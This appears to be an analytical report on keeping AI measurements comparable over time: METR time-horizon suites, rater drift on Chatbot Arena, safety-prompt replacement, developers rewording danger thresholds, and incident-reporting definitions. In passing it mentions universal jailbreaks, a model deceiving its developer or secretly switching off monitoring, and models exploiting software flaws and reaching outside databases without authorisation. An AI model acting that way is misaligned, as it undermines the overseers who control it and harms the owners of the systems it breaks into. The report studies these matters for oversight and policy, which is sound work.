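Since 2023, horizons have doubled every 165 days on version 1.0 and every 131 days on version 1.1, which means growth of about 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year, respectively. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 109 days on version 1.0 and 89 days on version 1.1. The two versions cover overlapping but not identical sets of models, so not all of the difference comes from the tests.

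METR also fitted a trend from 2019 onwards. It had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it combined their horizons from the old suite with later models' horizons from the new one. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both trends share their earliest points, which strongly influence the slope. Those older models' horizons might also have changed on the new suite, since the horizons of the two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%.

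METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. It considers the new suite better and accepts a slight change in what the metric measures. The trade is reasonable, and METR let readers judge it by publishing both sets of results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, still offers the old version next to the current one.

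The new version lasted only a few months. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and in May warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on those tasks. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days).

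The fall in doubling time from 131 to 110 days may come from the change of tasks rather than from faster progress. The newer figure covers later models as well as different tasks, and changing the tasks alone could shift the doubling time by weeks, as it did in January. Linking the November suite to version 1.1 requires models with horizons on both, preferably well below 16 hours, where the old suite still works. The models that made the new suite necessary are the least suitable for this, because their horizons are too long for the old suite to measure well.

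### Fitting a line through the anchors

With enough anchors, a publisher can estimate a formula that converts old scores into new ones. For time horizons, the simplest formula is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 N = \alpha + \beta \log_2 O$$

If the slope $\beta$ is 1, the new version multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, and doubling times don't change. If $\beta$ is above 1, the new version widens the relative differences between models, and progress looks faster.

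Costa fitted this line to the seven models with horizons on both of METR's versions and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with twice another's old horizon would have about 2.3 times its new horizon. Dropping any single model left the slope between 1.13 and 1.28. Fitting the seven pairs in METR's release gives a slope of about 1.26. METR's later error correction may explain the difference.

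The slope predicts the change in the trend quite well. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found. But the line is much worse at comparing two models. It converts the 16-fold growth from GPT-4 1106 to GPT-5 into 29-fold, while the growth measured on the new tasks was 59-fold. A link that is accurate enough for a trend can therefore be too inaccurate for deciding whether one model has crossed a danger threshold.

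Even the slope is uncertain. With seven anchors, Costa had an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differed from 1 only if the difference was at least about 25%. To detect a difference of 10%, he would need about 31 anchors with the same noise and spread, more than twice as many models as METR re-estimated. Doubling the spread improves the precision of the slope as much as quadrupling the number of anchors. The seven models in METR's release are badly spread, with two below 9 minutes and five above 55.

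Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, but they contain errors. Such errors tend to flatten a fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper.

Errors that affect all models alike do less damage to a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation he tried changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. He could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the time estimates for long tasks more than for short ones and so could change the slope.

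Costa's other example shows that the choice of scale can change the conclusion. He compared six models on the knowledge test MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. On raw percentages the slope is 1.31, which suggests that the new test exaggerates the differences between models. On a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, the slope is 0.98, as if the new test were harder for every model by the same amount. The publisher should choose the scale before seeing which one gives the more convenient trend. Even a slope of exactly 1 would not make these two tests equivalent, because MMLU-Pro asks different questions, offers more answer options and demands more reasoning.

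### When human judges become stricter

A publisher may need anchors even if it never changes its test, because human judges can become stricter or more lenient over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a clear case of this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The paper uses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model had changed, because its developer had fixed the version or its weights were public.

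Voters' idea of an acceptable answer changed over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years. But in 2024, voters who did pick a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise came from visitors asking harder questions. They had no access to the questions, but they did have labels for language, subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these and for conversation length reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. When they compared voters with their own earlier votes, they found a rise of 1.90 points. Voters were identified by network address, so one "voter" may be several people, but people who arrived later were also harsher from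 their first vote. Better AI had most likely raised everyone's expectations.

None of this was visible in the headline figure, which made the models look as if they had barely improved. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by only about 1 point, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, while voters became about 18 points harsher on the same pair of models. Better models must therefore have lowered the share by roughly 17 points. This estimate is crude, because the unchanged pairs are not a random sample of all the votes, but it uses the same decomposition as before, with a change in the judges in place of a change in the definition.

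Researchers can also use unchanged models to correct the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues used only the pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters became each month. They then subtracted this estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Because each model's correction came entirely from other models, this is good evidence that the drift affected them all in much the same way.

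Safety tests that rely on human judges can check whether the standard has shifted with little extra work. If raters label answers as harmful or harmless, the publisher can mix some answers from two years ago into each new batch without telling the raters which they are. If raters called 8% of those old answers harmful then and call 12% harmful now, the standard has moved by about four points, at least for answers of that kind.

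### Replacing safety prompts

Some tests have to keep changing their questions. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, launched with 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, and another AI model judges whether the answers are safe. The prompts are private, but they can still become outdated as models improve. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, an independent framework that gives 26 AI benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity. MLCommons notes that AILuminate scored 75 but will still degrade.

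MLCommons is therefore building a system to replace prompts when they stop working rather than on fixed dates. The system uses data to find prompts that hardly distinguish between models any more, or that nearly every model now passes, and replaces them with new ones from a reserve. After each exchange, it checks that the set still covers all 12 hazards and a range of difficulties, and requests new prompts to fill any gaps. Human reviewers take over where the judge model's verdict is uncertain, and every prompt has a record of who wrote it and why.

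Replacing prompts that every model passes with harder ones keeps a safety test useful, but it makes the raw failure rate hard to compare over time. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts. The publisher then replaces 400 of the prompts that every model passes, and the model gives unsafe answers to 20 of the new prompts as well as the original 20. Its failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, although the model hasn't changed.

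AILuminate's grades offer some protection, because most of them depend on how a model compares with a reference system built from open-weight models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Very Good" means less than half as many. If the reference fails 30 of the original 1,000 prompts and 60 of the new set, the model in the example fails two-thirds as many both times and remains "Good".

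Grading models relative to a reference only partly protects the comparison with past results. New prompts may expose a weakness that the reference has and the tested model lacks, or the reverse. The top grade, "Excellent", requires unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts regardless of the reference, so harder prompts alone can make a model lose that grade. And if MLCommons switches to a safer reference, every other model will immediately look worse, so such a switch needs a parallel run with both references.

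### Old models disappear and old answers leak

An AI evaluator may no longer have access to an old model, whereas a statistics office can usually find households willing to answer an old questionnaire. Developers withdraw models, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14. Two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, have figures on the new tasks only because METR ran them on the old harness before the developer withdrew them. When a developer announces that it will retire a model, evaluators should routinely run it on every test they may later need to link. If a test involves only marking answers, saved answers are enough, because evaluators can still mark them after the model is withdrawn.

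Open-weight models make more durable anchors because nobody can withdraw a saved copy, but the metric's publisher must also keep the software that runs them. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* points out that identical weights can give different outputs under different software, and that in a long task one small difference can change everything that follows. Results can also change when a test uses the live web. BrowseComp, which asks agents to find information online, depends on what the web contains that day, whereas BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents that an evaluator can reuse years later.

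Leaked answers cause a subtler error, because they exaggerate both the progress on the old test and the difficulty of the new one. Suppose models scored 50 on the old test at the earlier date and score 80 now, but 10 of those 80 points come from answers that the newer models saw in training. The newer models score 65 on the new test. The decomposition then shows a real gain of 30 points and a new test that is 15 points harder. Without the leak, it would show a gain of 20 points and a new test only 5 points harder.

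The evaluator can check for this with models trained before the old test came out, since they can't have seen its answers. If the new test looks much harder for recent models than for those early ones, a leak is a likely cause, though a new test can also be harder for strong models for other reasons. Keeping tasks private helps more. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, according to METR (2026).

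### When to declare a break

Anchors cannot link two tests that measure different things. METR's November update includes both tasks that a program can check and tasks that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can have a time horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks and still fail at this one. Putting both kinds of task on a single curve would hide that difference.

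Even tasks of the same type may behave differently once they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason in advance to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to continue beyond the present range. Human times are already least certain for METR's longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

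One way around this is to give up on a natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale by using models that were tested on more than one of them. The resulting series covers a longer period than any single benchmark could, and shows a roughly steady rise in capability. But the units have no meaning outside the scale, and the method assumes that the benchmarks largely measure the same ability. That assumption is plausible for coding and mathematics but doubtful for safety, where newer models can be both more capable and more willing to break rules.

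A publisher should declare a break instead of a link in any of these cases:

- The concept has changed. A test that compared models in one shared harness and now lets developers bring their own agent software is a different test, even with the same tasks.
- The anchors change places. If the old version ranks one model above another and the new version clearly reverses them, no formula that preserves the order can convert the scores.
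- The anchors don't reach far enough. A link based on models with horizons under five hours says little about one with a horizon of 27.
- The uncertainty of the link is larger than the change that readers care about.

A break in a metric loses less information than it seems to if the publisher draws it properly. The publisher should end the old line on the chart, start the new one after a visible gap, and print the scores of any model tested on both versions. Readers lose the long trend, but they can still see how scores changed under each version. If the publisher joins the lines anyway, the chart must show the uncertainty of the link, because news stories and policy papers will reproduce a smooth curve without its footnote.

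## Check whether a danger threshold has been moved

A bad benchmark score embarrasses a developer, but crossing a danger threshold obliges it to act, which may mean tightening security, restricting a release or stopping training. Each of these takes time and money while competitors carry on. The developer usually also wrote the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged this conflict of interest when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that its old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare them crossed, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

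A threshold is also easier to move than a score. Most thresholds are written as sentences, so a developer can change the result by replacing a verb, without causing a visible break in any chart.

### Compare the texts, then judge the model

Checking a threshold takes five steps:

1. Collect every version of the framework, with its footnotes and appendices, and save dated copies.
2. Compare the full texts with a program that marks every difference. Read the developer's own summary afterwards, to see what it left out.
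3. Sort the changes by what they affect: the trigger, the test, the required response, or who decides.
4. Note whether each change makes the framework stricter or looser, and which models were close to release at the time.
5. Apply the old wording to the new model.

The third step matters because a developer can leave a trigger unchanged and still require less when a model reaches it. The last step is a parallel run of the wording, in which the same model is judged under the old and new definitions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in all four ways.

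| What changed | Example from Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Trigger | October 2024: the ability to replicate autonomously no longer brings stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation |
| Test | October 2024: full assessments are due after six months of accumulated improvements, not three |
| Required response | May 2025: security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders |
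| Who decides | April 2026: the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust gains the power to approve outside reviewers |

The change to the test came after Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days late, which it disclosed on its version page. It explained there that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, but the count of late evaluations would improve partly because of the new rule.

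### Which thieves the safeguards must stop

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Until May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. On 14 May, version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

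Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the changelog, in which the company called this a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons. Anthropic said the main danger at this level was that many people would get an unguarded model and use it to make weapons. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, than through theft, and added that few employees could steal a model anyway.

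The argument has some force, although a thief could also pass a stolen model on to many people. The timing is harder to defend, because the argument relied on nothing new since version 2.1 had set the stricter standard six weeks earlier, and by May the company presumably knew which standard its security could meet. Anthropic published the change and a marked-up copy, but anyone who had read the March policy and then heard in May that ASL-3 was active would have overestimated what the safeguards covered.

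### A promise that lapsed

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that its policy at the time did not define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that the current policy did state which capabilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that these were still missing.

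Anthropic had recorded the change in the changelog entry for version 2.1. It explained that it dropped the promise because capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete corrected its article to note that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the version page.

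The summary on the version page, however, mentions only the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds and not the old one it replaced, so its readers would have thought the policy had only gained a commitment. "Quietly" is therefore about right for the web page but too strong for the document. The spokesperson also stressed that the board approves every change in consultation with the Trust. This guards against hasty changes, but it doesn't tell the public what has changed.

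### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Anthropic removed its earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks acceptable. It also moved the strongest security requirement, protection against theft by states, from its own obligations to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

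Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defends this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. On the day of the release, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had explicitly allowed it to revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He conceded that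 readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

Williams and Freund traced how that escape clause changed. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and came to think that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They still saw dropping the pause as a real loss, because a company that stops work sends a much stronger warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on.

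Anthropic announced and explained the change to the pause, so that part of the rewrite was not a quiet redefinition. Smaller changes got less attention. Williams and Freund found that the new policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories, along with the references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Such omissions are easy to miss in a complete rewrite, so the second step of the comparison is most useful when a developer has changed nearly everything.

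### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The changelog's only explanation is that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The old and new texts differ in two ways that work in opposite directions.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources. Since version 3.3, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and according to a footnote there may be only hundreds of them. This makes the threshold harder to cross. But the old wording required weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new wording requires only comparable damage, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

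The difference could affect how Anthropic classifies a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes trials from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from these trials has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Together, these results suggest that the model helps significantly but can't yet replace a leading specialist.

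Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the reworded threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. The model might not have crossed the old threshold either, because an exercise with harmless viruses can't show that a model could help cause damage far beyond a pandemic. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing its verdict under both wordings.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

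Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research three times since March 2025.

| Version | Trigger | What Anthropic would then have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), lower level | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
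| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), higher level | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing and algorithmic efficiency | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, and Risk Reports with outside review |
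| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, but specified as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | As in 3.0 |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level of 2025, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that level.

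On its version page, Anthropic described the April rewording as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it conceded "some substantive changes". It matters a great deal whether the threshold measures capabilities or productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, estimates that researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI already speeds them up about twelvefold, which would easily have crossed the threshold if it measured productivity. Still, Anthropic chose capabilities, which is the more natural reading of "two years of progress in one".

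The July version excluded another case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace relative to no AI, but the threshold is not crossed, because Anthropic also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly. The changelog describes this case openly and explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration.

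If AI normally improves by a factor of $G$ in a year, then at $a$ times the normal pace it improves by

$$G^{a}$$

In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so $G = 9$. Doubling the pace ($a = 2$) gives an 81-fold improvement in a year.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

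In the example, an acceleration of 1.97 gives 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold, but the measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish the two. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own estimate was about two, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. In the example, an acceleration of 1.1 would give 11-fold improvement, and 2.9 would give 585-fold.

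METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which easily meets Anthropic's requirement that a large contribution be "plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra went further, arguing that, on a plain reading, Anthropic had crossed it.

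### The share-offering filing and the system card

In early November, Anthropic warned in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra quotes it. The amendment added new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, published days later, the company decided that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz disputed that decision, citing METR's estimate.

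Both statements can be true, because a system card assesses one model, while a filing describes risks to the company for investors. METR's tests of a September version of Mythos 5.2 also support part of the system card's conclusion. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

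That finding concerns only the first half of the trigger, replacing the staff. The second half concerns the pace of progress rather than any one model, and a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. The company could therefore declare the threshold met because it expects a doubling, and still truthfully say that the model it just released did not cause one.

The policy attaches no probability or date to the word "expect". If Anthropic thinks there is a 40% chance of doubling the pace next quarter, it can say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold without expecting to. At 60%, it would expect a doubling, which by its own wording would already meet that part of the trigger. The policy also doesn't specify which index measures progress or which earlier period to compare against. METR compared the latest twelve months with the twelve before, but AI may already have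 been speeding up research in that earlier year.

Outsiders can't resolve these questions with the published figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. Ruling out the lower level was already difficult for Opus 4.6, so Mythos 5.2 would probably have counted as crossing it under the old rule. Anthropic would then have needed ASL-3 security, which it has, and a written safety case, much of which may be in its Risk Reports.

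The higher level matters more. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had already interpreted it as two years of progress in one, so a roughly twofold acceleration would have brought the company close to having to protect its models from states. It no longer has such a duty of its own. The trigger has moved somewhat since 2025, but the required response has shrunk much more.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

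OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The company replaced four risk levels with two, "High" and "Critical". It also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, leaving it to other policies, and moved autonomy to a list of research subjects. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had introduced SWE-bench Verified partly to measure the "Medium" level of autonomy. The rewrite left that benchmark without a corresponding threshold.

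The required response changed too. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a competitor's decision can now loosen the response while the trigger and the model stay the same. OpenAI's conditions include first confirming that the risks have changed and publicly disclosing the adjustment. Anthropic's old policy had a similar escape clause.

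OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, as a model neared the critical level for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 text, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Because reaching the level triggers a halt, the timing of a change to the definition matters as much as its content. OpenAI may have learned something about cyberattacks that justifies a better definition, but it should also apply the 2025 wording to the model that prompted the rewrite and publish the result.

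Outsiders can no longer tell whether an estimate meets Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research, because the change that Zhu documented removed the threshold's multiplier and baseline period. An estimate of 1.97 would be close to the old example of a doubling, but the new wording has no multiplier to compare it with.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about following the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

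The law makes it illegal to replace the text silently, but a developer can comply and still leave readers unsure what changed or why. The law doesn't define "material", so developers who call a change minor may conclude that they don't have to justify it. Nor does it require them to compare the old and new wording. Because developers have 30 days to explain a change, they can adopt a looser threshold and release a model under it before giving their reasons. American statistical agencies, by contrast, must announce a change of method before they publish the first figure it affects.

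The duty also applies only to the framework a developer uses to comply. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and its scaling policy does not adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A change to a threshold in the scaling policy might therefore need no legal justification unless the compliance framework changes too, so anyone comparing versions should collect both documents.

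The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to attach a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, the date, and an account of how and why the framework changed. They must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework and any update within five business days of confirming it. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act.

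### What a good change log contains

Anthropic goes beyond California's minimum in some respects. It has promised to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences. Its changelog covers every version since 2023, and its version page still offers the old texts. By late May 2026, the page also had marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Those three versions demoted the replication threshold, ended the promise to define the next level, and removed the pause commitment. A marked-up comparison of a full rewrite is messy, but one for version 2.1 would have been easy to read.

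A changelog entry should quote the old and new wording, state whether the change makes the framework stricter or looser, and name any model whose classification could depend on it. For the insider change, it might have read: "This change makes the framework looser. ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders. We expect to apply it to Claude Opus 4 this month." Those three lines would save readers from having to compare two long documents.

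Goals also need to be checked for changes, because a developer can replace one it has missed. Anthropic's policy has a rule against making roadmap goals less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve them, and Risk Reports must list changed and missed goals. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them. Someone checking whether the original goal was met needs its exact wording.

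Anthropic has promised to keep past roadmaps online for this purpose. It also hosts old versions of its scaling policy, but it has committed to keeping only the current one on its website. Anyone who may need to apply today's thresholds to next year's models can save a copy now in case it is taken down.

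## Count AI incidents the same way from year to year

Incident counts record what happens despite danger thresholds, which are supposed to trigger action before AI does serious harm. The people who keep these counts rely on journalists, volunteers and the companies involved to report events, and they disagree about which events qualify.

### One late ambulance, five counts

The public databases use broad definitions. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, quote the OECD's definition of an incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. A later OECD wording adds disruption of critical infrastructure and classes events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as hazards. The AI Incident Database also counts near harm and requires only an allegation.

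California's SB 53 is much narrower. It obliges frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. Roughly, this means that a single event involving the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
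- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same list but allows only 72 hours to report. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents.

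Suppose an emergency call centre in Munich uses an AI system, built on an American company's most advanced model, to decide which calls get an ambulance first. The system ranks a heart attack as a minor case. The ambulance comes 40 minutes late, the patient's heart is permanently damaged, and a local newspaper reports the story.

| Count | The patient is harmed | A dispatcher corrects the error in time |
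|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, if its monitor picks up the story | As a hazard, not an incident |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if someone submits it and an editor accepts it | Yes, as near harm, on the same conditions |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once its rules for high-risk systems apply | No |

The event doesn't count under the two American laws because a wrong ranking isn't one of the four things they list. If a model secretly switched off its developer's monitoring and nobody was hurt, that would count under these laws but probably not under the others. Two accurate counts can therefore move in opposite directions.

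Worrying behaviour by a frontier model can fall outside California's list of critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, mentions models that have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53, such a break-in counts only if it injures someone, does catastrophic damage or involves deceiving the developer in the way the law describes.

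### What moves a count besides harm

The AI Incident Database counted 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 2024, or about 30 a month. The OECD's monitor found 435 in January 2026 alone. Most of that gap must come from how the two collect incidents, since only the monitor searches the news automatically. If the OECD added languages to its search or changed the software that sorts the articles, its count would change.

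The database's count also depends on how much spare time a few people have. When Agarwal and Nene examined it in May 2024, it held 657 incidents. One person had submitted 23% of them, and four named people had submitted about half. If the most active contributor had stopped submitting for a year, the count could have fallen by a fifth or more, unless others had submitted the same events. The most common news sources were American and British, with The Guardian first, so the Munich case would have been more likely to be included if it had happened in London.

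Reviewers also disagree about which events count as incidents. A rival database, AIAAIC, had 905 entries on the same day. Agarwal and Nene looked at six of its entries from 2024 and doubted that three of them would count as incidents under every definition. One of the three was about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which did not obviously harm anyone.

Grouping reports of the same incident can reduce a total by more than 40%. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied American crash reports for highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They found 1,692 records but only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and several companies often reported the same crash. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported every Cruise incident.

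Incident counts also depend on how much a system is used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system that covers more miles or serves more users has more opportunities to produce a reportable event. Industry association estimates collected in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) imply that autonomous vehicles drove about 26 million miles in the United States in the year to June 2024 and about 75 million in the following eleven months. Reported crashes could have doubled from the first period to the second even as crashes per mile fell.

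### The crash-reporting change of June 2025

NHTSA's amended crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025. For vehicles that drive themselves, rather than assist a driver, the rules changed as follows.

| Crash | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck | Report | Report within five days |
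| Other crash with damage above $1,000 | Report | Report the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | Report the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | Report | No report |

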